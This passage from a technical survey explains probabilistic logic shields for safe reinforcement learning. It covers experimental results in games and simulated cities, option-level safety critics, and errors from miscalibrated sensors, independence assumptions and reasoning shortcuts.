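| Return | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A small weight on the safety loss prevented many violations while barely reducing reward. A weight of α = 5 was worse on both measures than no safety loss (α = 0), possibly because the safety loss outweighed the reward and kept the agent from learning the game. The benefit came from Stars and Car Racing. In Pacman, no weight produced fewer violations than α = 0.

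For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues chose the α and ε that minimised violations in each setting, then reported the same runs they had used to choose them. This favours agents with a parameter to tune, since picking the best of several noisy results makes them look better than they are. Tuning does not explain PLPG's lead, however. With α fixed at 0.1 in all six settings, PLPG would still have had far fewer violations than the other agents (a score of 0.35) and a higher return (0.74).

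The agents trained and were scored on the same map in every episode, so the results do not show how well they would handle a new one. The comparison did not include PPO-Lagrangian or a penalty for violations. The games are small, and Car Racing used five discrete actions instead of its original continuous steering, which ProbLog could not handle.

### Later tests and software

Ascari and colleagues, a group that included two of the original authors, ran PPO with the one-step shield again. They used LogiCity, a simulated city in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering cells occupied by pedestrians. They trained each agent with ten seeds. The sensors had no noise and the rules contained no probabilities, so the shield worked as a mask.

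On a map of 43 by 43 cells, the shielded agent had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The shield probably did not cause this failure, because plain PPO did not learn the task either. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and the safe route included a long detour. On a smaller map, the environment forced the agent to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3. The shielded agent learned a nearly optimal route there, but it violated the safety constraints much more often than an agent whose shield evaluated whole manoeuvres.

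*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) adapts PLPG to environments with continuous states and actions. It uses the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps instead of the safety of the next action, and keeps the α-weighted penalty.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents a code base that makes probabilistic logic shields easier to try in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeon games. The user writes the rules in a ProbLog file and supplies a function that turns observations into sensor values. Creating the shield, attaching it to PPO and starting training then takes three lines of code.

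The code base includes four environments:

- a walk along a cliff of lava
- a locked room whose layout changes in every episode
- a room with monsters that chase the agent
- a slippery floor with randomly placed lava

In the locked room, the shield also steers the agent to fetch the key before trying the door, so it helps with the task as well as with safety. According to the project page, *NeSy MiniHack*, the shielded agent learns faster and dies much less often in training than an unshielded one. The paper describes a demonstration and gives no table of results. All four environments provide perfect sensors.

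Visitors to the project's website can add lava to a level, give a shield to an agent that trained without one, or replace a trained agent's shield. Debot and colleagues write that the agent remains safe after such changes without retraining. With perfect sensors, a shield can keep an agent from stepping directly into newly added lava, but on the slippery floor the agent may still slide into lava after choosing a safer direction. The agent may also perform poorly, since it may never have learned a route around the new lava.

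## Safety beyond the next step

The action safeties in Yang and colleagues' shield cover the next step, or at most a few, while an episode can last for hundreds. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the agent stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To raise that probability to 0.99, each step must be safe with probability of about 0.9999. Shields that compute long-run risk from a full model account for this accumulation, but a probabilistic logic shield has no such model.

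### When the safer step is the wrong one

Besides the problem of accumulated risk, the safest next step can lead to disaster later. Suppose a drone is over a lake with a low battery. Flying on is perfectly safe for the next minute, but the battery will run out before the drone reaches the shore. Landing on a windy pier succeeds with probability 0.9, and after a successful landing the drone stays safe.

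If the base policy chooses between the two by coin toss, the drone survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The shield sees a safety of 1 for flying on and 0.9 for landing, so it shifts probability toward flying on:

| | Fly on | Land | Safety of the next step | Probability of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.450 |
| Reweighted once | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.953 | 0.426 |
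| Reweighted five times | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.963 | 0.334 |
| Safest action only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth column rises from row to row, as expected from the proof that reweighting never lowers the policy safety. But the proof covers only the next step, and here a stronger shield makes the drone more likely to crash. A threshold shield with a limit of 5 percent would forbid the landing, so the drone would certainly crash. If the same reweighting formula used long-run safeties, 0 for flying on and 0.9 for landing, the drone would always choose the pier and survive with probability 0.9.

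Once the drone has flown on, it is in an irrecoverable state, a term from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022). These states are similar to the dangerous states that a blocking shield avoids. The paper assumes that harm follows from an irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps, H*. For a car heading toward a pedestrian, H* is at most the time the car needs to stop. In a world without randomness, a perfect planner that looks at least H* steps ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones.

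### Writing future steps into the program

The most direct remedy is to add future steps to the ProbLog program. Yang and colleagues did this for Pacman with a two-step program that has 12 sensors for ghosts up to two cells away. In the program, the agent takes its chosen action and then stands still for one step. At each step, a ghost may stay where it is or move to any neighbouring cell. An action is unsafe if a ghost could be in the agent's cell after either step.

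If a ghost is two cells above the agent, moving up and standing still are both unsafe, because the ghost could catch the agent within two steps. Moving left, right or down puts the agent three cells away and counts as safe. But a ghost in the next cell can reach every cell the agent could move to, so all five actions get a safety of 0 and the shield gives no guidance. The agent could actually keep running, but the program models it as stopping after one move. The shield still helps the agent keep its distance before a ghost gets that close.

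Yang and colleagues also measured what happens as the program looks further ahead:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (seconds) | Evaluation (seconds) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

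Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by 30 percent and slightly raised the return. Most of the benefit came from adding the second step. The two-step scores match those of the game with one ghost, where a violation score of 1 means 7,000 violations. On that scale, even the three-step agent committed about 4,000 violations.

The fourth step made the circuit 45 times as large. At 27.39 seconds per evaluation, running one evaluation at each of the 600,000 training steps in the main experiments would take 190 days. Yang and colleagues did not train an agent with this shield.

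A longer program also needs rules about how everything near the agent moves. A few lines are enough for ghosts that can go anywhere, but rules for traffic would require much of the environment model that the shield was meant to make unnecessary.

### Looking ahead in a simulator or a learned model

A shield can also try out future actions in a simulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) did this for trained game-playing agents. With a look-ahead of five steps and no further training, the agents fully satisfied the safety properties that need only a short look-ahead. Here too, the computation grows exponentially with the look-ahead, because an agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves and almost ten million sequences of ten moves. One property of the game Bowling would have required a look-ahead of hundreds of frames.

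If there is no simulator, the agent can learn a model of the environment from experience. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses such a model to simulate many possible futures under the agent's current policy. If too many of them include a safety violation, a backup policy takes over.

Goodall and Belardinelli's theory bounds the number of simulated futures needed to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. If the model is exact, 738 are enough. With a learned model, the bound is 2,952, and the model's error in the probability of any next event must be at most 0.05/n, where n is the number of steps ahead. For 50 steps, the limit is 0.001. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding.

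Small errors matter so much because the model's predictions become its next inputs. Thomas and colleagues kept their simulated futures to ten steps, which worked slightly better than five. They used the simulations to train the agent with a penalty rather than to block actions. In their setting, which has no randomness, a large enough penalty does make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. If an agent that reaches an unsafe state pays C at every step from then on, it is enough that

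C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps of the mistake, but 151 if it can take 500.

### Learning the long-run risk directly

A *safety critic* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates the risk of future harm after an action. The agent can consult it without simulating anything. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic Q to satisfy

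Q(s, a) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise γ times the average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. Each estimate is corrected by the one that follows it, so knowledge of a failure spreads backwards from the states where it happened to the decisions that led there. The shield blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a limit.

The critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so Srinivasan and colleagues first train it on an easier task where failures do little damage, then use it to protect the agent on a harder one. In simulation, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time while learning the second task, about a third as often as an agent without the critic. The safety proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact, that the first task covers every state and action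 the agent will meet in the second, and that a safe action always exists.

The discount factor γ also distorts the estimates. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps counts as a risk of only 0.37. But without the discount, the equation can have many solutions, just as the equation for a car that stays parked reduced to r(s) = r(s). In one solution every state is unsafe, and training can settle on it. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. It keeps the undiscounted equation and avoids the all-unsafe solution by giving the critic examples of states known to be safe, but its theory covers only environments without randomness.

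A critic can instead predict safety over a fixed number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) did this for a simulated four-legged robot, which may stumble well before it falls. They trained the critic on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. Looking ahead 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the shield intervened more and the robot tended to perform worse.

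### Shielding whole behaviours

In November 2026 Ascari and colleagues combined a safety critic with the probabilistic logic shield. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), evaluates *options*, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection". An option o consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy π_o that chooses the individual actions, and a probability β_o(s) of ending when the agent arrives in state s. The agent picks an option, follows it until it ends and then picks another.

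The safety of an option is the product of its action safeties, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. If driving to the next intersection takes three steps with safeties of 0.99, 0.9 and 1, the option's safety is 0.891. The same number follows from a recursive equation:

P(safe | s, o) = average of P(safe | s, a) · [β_o(s′) + (1 − β_o(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)],

where the average runs over the option's actions a and the next states s′. The first factor is the safety of the current step. The bracket is 1 if the option ends in s′, and otherwise it is the safety of the rest of the option. In the example, the last step has a safety of 1, the last two have 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and all three have 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

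Multiplying the step safeties treats the risks at different steps as independent once the states and actions are known. This can overstate the risk when the same uncertainty affects several steps. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a road is icy, and any ice would cause a crash. Multiplying over five steps gives a safety of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, but the true figure is 0.9.

The average requires the transition probabilities, which the agent does not have, so a critic P̂ learns it from experience. After each step the critic computes a target

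y = P(safe | s, a) · [β_o(s′) + (1 − β_o(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′, o)]

and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way there:

P̂(safe | s, o) ← P̂(safe | s, o) + α · [y − P̂(safe | s, o)].

Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the step has a safety of 0.9, and the option continues in a state with an estimate of 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.522. The ProbLog program has already computed the step's safety for the ordinary shield, so computing the target takes no further logical inference. Episodes also don't have to end when something goes wrong, as they do for the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues.

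The shield then applies the usual reweighting formula to options instead of actions. A single action is an option that lasts one step, so the original shield is a special case.

### Why the equation has one solution

Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursive equation has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, N, whatever state it starts in. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could compute this solution exactly by starting with any guess between 0 and 1 for each state and applying the right-hand side N times.

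After k rounds, the initial guess affects the estimate only through runs of the option that last more than k steps. Estimates that started from two different guesses therefore differ by at most the original difference times the probability of such a run. After N rounds that probability is zero, so every initial guess gives the same answer. No discount factor is needed, so a crash at the end of an option counts in full.

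Without the time limit, the result can fail. If an option "stay parked" never ends and is safe at every step, the equation reduces to the option's safety being equal to itself, so any number solves it. A designer can give such an option a maximum duration, but the state must then include the elapsed time, because β_o depends only on the state.

The theorem applies to exact calculation and does not show that a neural network trained on a limited number of transitions will get close to the solution.

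The equation also measures safety only until an option ends, so how far ahead the shield accounts for danger depends on where the designer lets options end. If "fly on" lasts until the drone lands or falls into the lake, its safety is 0, and the shield always chooses the pier. If it ends at a buoy halfway across, its safety is 1, and reweighting does the same harm as before. Risks still add up from one option to the next. Ten options with a safety of 0.99 each have a combined safety of 0.90.

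### Tests in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, the simulated city in which their one-step shield had failed on the large map and allowed many violations on the smaller one. About half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. The agent knows its position and whether it is school time. The team wrote four options by hand, each of which takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction. All agents trained for 500,000 steps.

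On the smaller map, where the agent has to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3, every method learned a nearly optimal route. The difference was in safety. The table shows how many fewer violations POS had than three alternatives:

| Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step shield on single actions | 98% | 75% |
| Options with a penalty for violations | 99% | 79% |
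| Options with a Lagrangian cost limit | 99% | 80% |

The Lagrangian agent had 77 violations in tuning runs with the chosen settings, so the last row corresponds to roughly one violation for the first kind of critic and 15 for the second.

On the large map, POS had almost no violations when its critic was trained beforehand. When the critic was trained while the agent learned, POS had 83 percent fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 87 percent fewer than an agent with options and no safety mechanism. Those were the only other agents that reliably reached the goal. In the tuning runs, agents with a penalty had an average return of 0 at all six penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 1, although reaching the goal was worth 1.

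The critic added at most about a minute of computing time per 100,000 steps on a laptop. With a neural critic trained along the way, those steps took 156 seconds on the large map and 193 seconds on the smaller one. With the one-step shield, they took 182 and 126 seconds.

The comparison with the one-step shield doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because POS also lets the agent plan in longer moves. On the smaller map, the one-step shield was also at a disadvantage because its program had no rule for the forced repetition of actions. Such a rule would have helped only in part, because when the agent has just moved toward a pedestrian and is now in the adjacent cell, every action carries a risk of at least 30 percent. To avoid that risk, a shield has to act a step earlier, when moving closer still looks safe.

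These conditions were favourable for learning option safety because the sensors had no noise, the pedestrians' positions depended only on whether it was school time, and streets between intersections divide naturally into options. Ascari and colleagues leave learning the options themselves to future work and propose a realistic driving simulator as the next test. Even in LogiCity, the critic's input on the smaller map did not include the previous action, so it had to average over the directions from which the agent might have arrived.

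### The price of a learned estimate

A shield with a correct model can account for long-run risks before the agent takes its first step, whereas a critic has to learn them. In one version of POS, the critic is a table that initially gives every option a safety of 0.5, so reweighting changes nothing at first. Training the critic beforehand solves this, but the critic can learn that an option is dangerous only from transitions in which an agent carried it out. This training therefore requires a simulator or another setting where mistakes are acceptable. The 98 percent reduction applies to an agent whose critic was trained beforehand.

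The estimates also depend on which states the agent has visited. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that profitable states can look safer than others simply because the agent visits them more often and has narrower estimates for them. A neural critic also outputs a number for states it was never trained on, with no data to support it.

If an option has no chance of ending safely according to a model, reweighting rules it out. The neural critic in POS, however, cannot output exactly 0, because its last layer uses a function that only approaches 0. Ascari and colleagues raise that function to the second or fourth power to make it easier for the network to output very small probabilities. Reward can still override this shield during training, as it can the one-step shield.

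POS has no bound on the harm an inaccurate critic can cause. ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, has such a bound, but it depends on the critic's largest error, which is unknown during training. The robust shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built from sampled transitions also have a guarantee, but they require estimates of the transition probabilities, which an option critic is designed to work without.

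## Errors in the sensors, the attributes and the rules

According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a shield keeps an agent's decisions safe "within the assumed model". In a probabilistic logic shield, the model consists of sensor readings, state attributes and rules. The program can compute a high action safety even when one of them is wrong.

### Rounding

A blocking shield rounds a fire reading of 0.4 to "no fire". The error grows when a rule combines several readings. Suppose driving over a wide crossing is unsafe if anyone is in any of its three lanes, and the reading for each lane is 0.4. After rounding, the shield treats all three lanes as empty and driving as perfectly safe. But if the readings are independent, the probability that someone is on the crossing is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

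Rounding can also exaggerate a danger. If a bend is dangerous only when the road is wet and the tyres are worn, and the sensor readings give each condition a probability of 0.6, rounding both to 1 makes the danger certain. Its probability is 0.36 if the two conditions are independent.

A designer can lower the cut-off if a missed fire is worse than a false alarm. But in the grid where the four neighbouring cells had readings of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.05 would forbid every move, and the agent would stand still. A shield that uses the probabilities directly can still steer the agent towards the two cells at 0.1.

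Rounding matters most when many readings fall in the middle of the range. Yang and colleagues used accurate sensors, which probably produced few such readings. This would explain why rounding did not increase violations in their experiments.

### Accurate but overconfident sensors

A sensor is *calibrated* if its readings match the frequencies of what it detects. Of all the images with a reading of 0.8 for "obstacle", 80 percent should contain one. An accurate sensor can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a network gives 1,000 images a reading of 0.0001, and 10 of them contain an obstacle. The network has classified 99 percent of the images correctly, but obstacles are 100 times as common as its readings indicate.

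This error carries over into the shield's calculations. Using the rule that accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash 90 percent of the time, the program computes an action safety of 0.99991, but the true figure is 0.991. Over 100 such decisions, the agent would seem to have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a crash, when its real chance is 40 percent.

Yang and colleagues checked the accuracy of their sensors on 100 images and did not report calibration. That is too few images to measure rare errors well, since a network that misreads 3 percent of images would still read all 100 correctly about 5 percent of the time. With more labelled images, a designer can correct the readings to match the observed frequencies, which in the example means replacing 0.0001 with 0.01.

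*Conformal prediction* instead uses labelled images to turn the network's single best guess into a set of guesses that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this idea for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Suppose that in 95 percent of the labelled images, the network gave the aircraft's true position a probability of at least 0.08. For a new image, the set then contains every position to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08. If the network outputs 0.70 for "slightly left", 0.25 for "centre" and 0.05 for "far left", the set contains the first two.

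The shield allows an action only if a shield with perfect sensors would allow it in every position in the set. If the set contains positions that require opposite corrections, there may be no allowed action, and the aircraft is then *stuck*. Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft, with 15 combinations of position and heading. Requiring higher confidence made the sets larger, which led to fewer failures but left the robot stuck more often. At 95 percent confidence, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best guess.

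The 95 percent is an average over images like those used for calibration, and the agent's behaviour determines which images it sees. Suppose the sets contain the true position 99 percent of the time in the middle of the taxiway and 60 percent of the time at its edge. If 90 percent of the calibration images come from the middle, the average is about 95 percent. For an aircraft that spends half its time at the edge, the sets contain the true position only about 80 percent of the time. Scarbro and colleagues promise "local safety" for each action in their abstract, but for this reason they leave the proof to future work. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield running, rebuilding the sets and repeating the process.

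### Facts that depend on each other

Even calibrated readings can mislead a shield when it combines them. Suppose a racing car's camera shows that there is grass on exactly one side of the car, but not which side. The correct reading for each side is 0.5. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent, which gives the wrong probability for every combination:

| | True probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|
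| Grass on at least one side | 1 | 0.75 |
| Grass on both sides | 0 | 0.25 |
| Grass on exactly one side | 1 | 0.5 |

Under Yang and colleagues' rules for the racing game, accelerating is unsafe when there is grass on exactly one side. Its action safety should be 0 here, but the program computes 0.5. Turning left is unsafe when there is grass only on the left, so its safety should be 0.5, but the program computes 0.75. If the image clearly showed which side had the grass, the readings would be 1 and 0, and the assumption would cause no error.

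A designer can state the dependency as an annotated disjunction:

`0.5::grass(left); 0.5::grass(right).`

An extra fact and two rules have the same effect:

```
0.5::left_side.
grass(left) :- left_side.
grass(right) :- not(left_side).
```

Either way, the sensor network has to output probabilities for the alternatives instead of a separate reading for each side. To describe every possible dependency among the 12 ghost sensors in Pacman, it would have to output 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 numbers. But if there is only one ghost, it can be in only one cell, so a single annotated disjunction with 12 numbers is enough.

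Researchers disagree about how much harm the independence assumption does when a network learns from logical rules. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) consider a network that reads a traffic light and learns from the rule that red and green are never on together. If the network treats the lights as independent and gives them probabilities r and g of being on, the rule holds with probability 1 − r · g, which equals 1 only if r or g is 0. Training on the rule therefore pushes the network to decide that one particular light is off, even without evidence about which. The network cannot represent a 0.5 chance that only red is on and a 0.5 chance that only green is on. They prove that the same bias toward certainty arises for logical constraints in general.

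Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this training used only examples that satisfy the rule. They represented the lights by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included examples that broke the rule. Two independent networks then learned to read the lights almost perfectly, although the training data did not label which lights were on. When they left out the examples that broke the rule, the bias returned. They add that independent facts do not make languages such as DeepProbLog less expressive, because rules can combine these facts into dependent statements.

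*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, a second paper by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), accepts the point about expressive power but notes that researchers rarely add the extra facts in practice. It also argues that the traffic-light experiment was too easy, because its examples left only one way to read the digits.

The limit on what independent facts can express still affects a shield whose sensors learned from labelled images, though the dispute about training doesn't. Yang and colleagues' programs list sensor readings as separate facts, so their shields can make the error in the table whenever an image leaves related facts uncertain.

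### Missing attributes

Sometimes two states have the same attributes but differ in safety. In the example of the car that drives toward a wall in cell 5 at a speed of 0, 1 or 2, the shield might receive the car's cell but not its speed. In cell 2, the car can accelerate safely from speed 0 but not from speed 1.

The shield has to treat both cars alike. If it forbids every action that is dangerous at some speed, it allows only braking in cells 2, 3 and 4. A car that stops in cell 2 can then never leave, although it could safely have gone on to cell 4.

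A probabilistic shield could average over the speeds instead. If the car is parked 90 percent of the times it chooses an action in cell 2, accelerating there has an average safety of 0.9. But this number depends on how the agent drives. If training makes the agent approach faster, so that it is parked only 40 percent of those times, the true safety drops to 0.4 while the program still uses 0.9.

Yang and colleagues' racing game also lacked an attribute for speed. One remedy is to add speed to the rules and give the sensor network two consecutive camera images, because a single image does not show speed.

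Records of past episodes can help designers find such gaps. If an action with a computed safety of 0.99 leads to a violation 10 percent of the time, something in the model is wrong. If the violations occur mostly at high speed, the missing attribute is probably speed.

### Tracking what the agent cannot see

A shield that uses only the current sensor readings can miss a hazard that is temporarily hidden. When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, for example, the camera's reading for "pedestrian" falls to 0, and the shield treats the road as clear even though the pedestrian may step out again.

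A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for such problems by tracking the set of states the agent could be in. After each action, the shield collects all possible successors of the states in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if every set that could result still leaves a safe way to continue.

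This solves the problem of the car with the unknown speed. In cell 2, the set contains speeds 0, 1 and 2, and the shield allows only braking. If the car is still in cell 2 after braking, its speed must now be 0, and if it has moved to cell 3, its speed must be 1. With the speed known, the shield can again allow every action that is safe at that speed, and the car can move on to cell 4.

The shield needs a list of all possible transitions and of the observations each state can produce, but not their probabilities. For rules that only specify what to avoid, listing extra transitions just makes the shield more cautious, as in a safety game, but omitting a possible one can invalidate the guarantee. Yang and colleagues consider this need for an environment model a disadvantage compared with their own shield.

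Carr and colleagues tested the method in six grid worlds with several learning algorithms. With REINFORCE, one of these algorithms, agents without a shield broke the rules in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. Telling an unshielded agent which states were possible helped it learn but did not make it safe. The researchers also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Agents that lost it all at once had 1,867 violations during training, compared with 27 for agents whose shield was applied less and less often.

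A set of possible states doesn't record how probable each one is. If the camera could occasionally mistake any position for any other, no image would rule out a position, and the shield might have to block every action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore tracks *beliefs*, which assign a probability to each state. It assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state and has a set of labelled images that show how often the sensor confuses one state with another.

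From these images, they compute an interval for the probability of each reading in each state. These probabilities don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, so a new policy doesn't invalidate the intervals, though it can invalidate conformal sets. Fog or a dirty lens can still invalidate the intervals if it pushes the probabilities outside them.

With intervals, an observation leads to a range of beliefs instead of a single one. In Scarbro and Mangal's example, there are two states, and the probability of the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of the first state is

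0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538,

and the highest is 0.871. If an action is safe only in the first state and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoints of all the intervals would compute 0.727 and allow it.

Let β be the required probability that an action is allowed in the true state, and γ the probability that an allowed action keeps the agent in a safe region. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the agent stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95, the strictest setting in the experiments, and γ = 1, this lower bound falls to 0.36 after 20 steps.

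Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on the taxiway task and on a grid with hidden obstacles, using 200 simulated runs per setting. The table shows the results at the threshold with the fewest failures. The remaining runs ended safely.

| Shield based on | Taxiway: failed | Taxiway: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
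| Set of possible states (Carr and colleagues) | – | nearly all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The range of beliefs reduced failures compared with a single belief, but it left the agent stuck more often. In a separate test with different taxiway images, the agent failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent with the conformal shield, while with the range of beliefs it failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. A low failure rate therefore means little unless getting stuck is harmless. It may be harmless on a taxiway, where a plane can stop and call for help, but a plane cannot stop in the air.

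Computing the range of beliefs was practical in the two tasks in the table, which have 16 and 50 states, but not in two others with 82 and 344. For the larger two, Scarbro and Mangal used a faster method that samples possible beliefs but has no proof of safety.

### Wrong and incomplete rules

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote the safety rules by hand. These people can overlook a danger, as in the racing program that allows every action when there is grass on both sides. They can also overlook an exception, as in a rule that a car must always stop at a red light, even when this keeps it from making way for an ambulance.

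Rules that are too strict are harder to find than rules that are too lenient, which lead to accidents after actions that the shield classified as safe. If a rule in a blocking shield is too strict, the agent never takes the forbidden action, so its experience contains no evidence that the action was harmless. With a reweighting shield, the agent may still take the action and gather that evidence, but it will also sometimes take actions that really are dangerous.

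The probabilities in a rule are the easiest part to learn. If 45 of 50 recorded attempts to accelerate toward an obstacle ended in a crash, the estimated probability for the crash rule is 0.9. Fierens and colleagues' work on ProbLog also covers learning from records that don't show whether some of the facts were true.

Learning a rule nobody has thought of is harder, because the data must include examples of the harm. Suppose harm occurs only when two independent conditions, each present in 1 percent of states, coincide. A record of 10,000 independently sampled states has a 37 percent chance of containing no such case. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) aim for an agent that never repeats the same mistake. Carr and colleagues point out that such an agent has to take catastrophic actions before it can learn from them.

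Adding learned rules to handwritten ones is less risky than replacing the handwritten ones. An unnecessary prohibition reduces the agent's reward and may leave it stuck, but removing a necessary one can allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Sensors that learn the wrong concepts

The sensors can be trained together with the policy, since derivatives can pass through a ProbLog program to the networks that supply its facts. But the networks may then learn the wrong meanings for the attributes while still satisfying the rules, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

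*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns only from examples of when to stop and when to go. If the network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops when it should, so the training data doesn't correct the mistake.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If a pedestrian is present during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the car drives on.

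Marconato and colleagues measure the problem by counting the ways a network can misread the attributes and still get every label right. With two attributes, pedestrian and red light, there are four combinations. "Go" fits only the combination with no pedestrian and no red light, so the network has to read that one correctly. "Stop" fits the other three, and the network can read each of them as any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 ways to get every label right, 26 of which are shortcuts because they misread at least one combination.

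In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues show how easily a network can learn a shortcut. They trained 20 networks on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones, labeled only by whether the two digits were different. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

Independent readings also prevent a network from representing uncertainty about which interpretation is right. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, it also gives a probability of 0.5 that the digits differ, so it can no longer predict the label. A network that outputs one probability for each combination can assign 0.5 to "0 and 1" and 0.5 to "1 and 0". These probabilities imply that the digits differ but leave open which one is the 1. Van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network successfully, but they had to use a different loss function.

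More informative labels can remove a shortcut. If the labels gave the sum of the two digits, a single network that reads both would have to learn their correct values. Van Krieken and colleagues say that labelling the attributes directly is the most reliable remedy, but costly.

Training can also make the sensors less accurate if the safety loss is allowed to change them. The loss falls as the computed safety of the policy rises, and the easiest way to raise that value is for the sensors to stop reporting obstacles. For the car at the red light, obstacle readings of 0 would give every action a safety of 1 and reduce the loss to zero. The shield would then leave the base policy unchanged, and the car would accelerate half the time instead of 24 percent of the time.

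The fixed, pretrained sensors of Yang and colleagues avoid both problems. The researchers generated the training images, so they had the correct readings for every image. Because the sensors were fixed, neither the reward nor the safety loss could later change what "fire" or "grass" meant. But fixed sensors keep their mistakes, and they may do worse on images unlike their training images. A designer can still update them with newly labelled images, as long as the reward and the safety loss play no part in their training.

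## Shields for several agents and for language-model agents

If two drones approach a narrow gap from opposite sides, either can fly through safely alone, but they crash if both fly through at once. Whether one drone's action is safe therefore depends on what the other does at the same moment, and neither drone controls the other.

### One shield per agent

Chatterji and Acar give every agent its own ProbLog program. At each step, each agent's shield reweights that agent's policy, and the environment then receives all the chosen actions together. Chatterji and Acar also widen the meaning of "safe" to cover any norm a designer can write as a rule, such as "cooperate with the other player".

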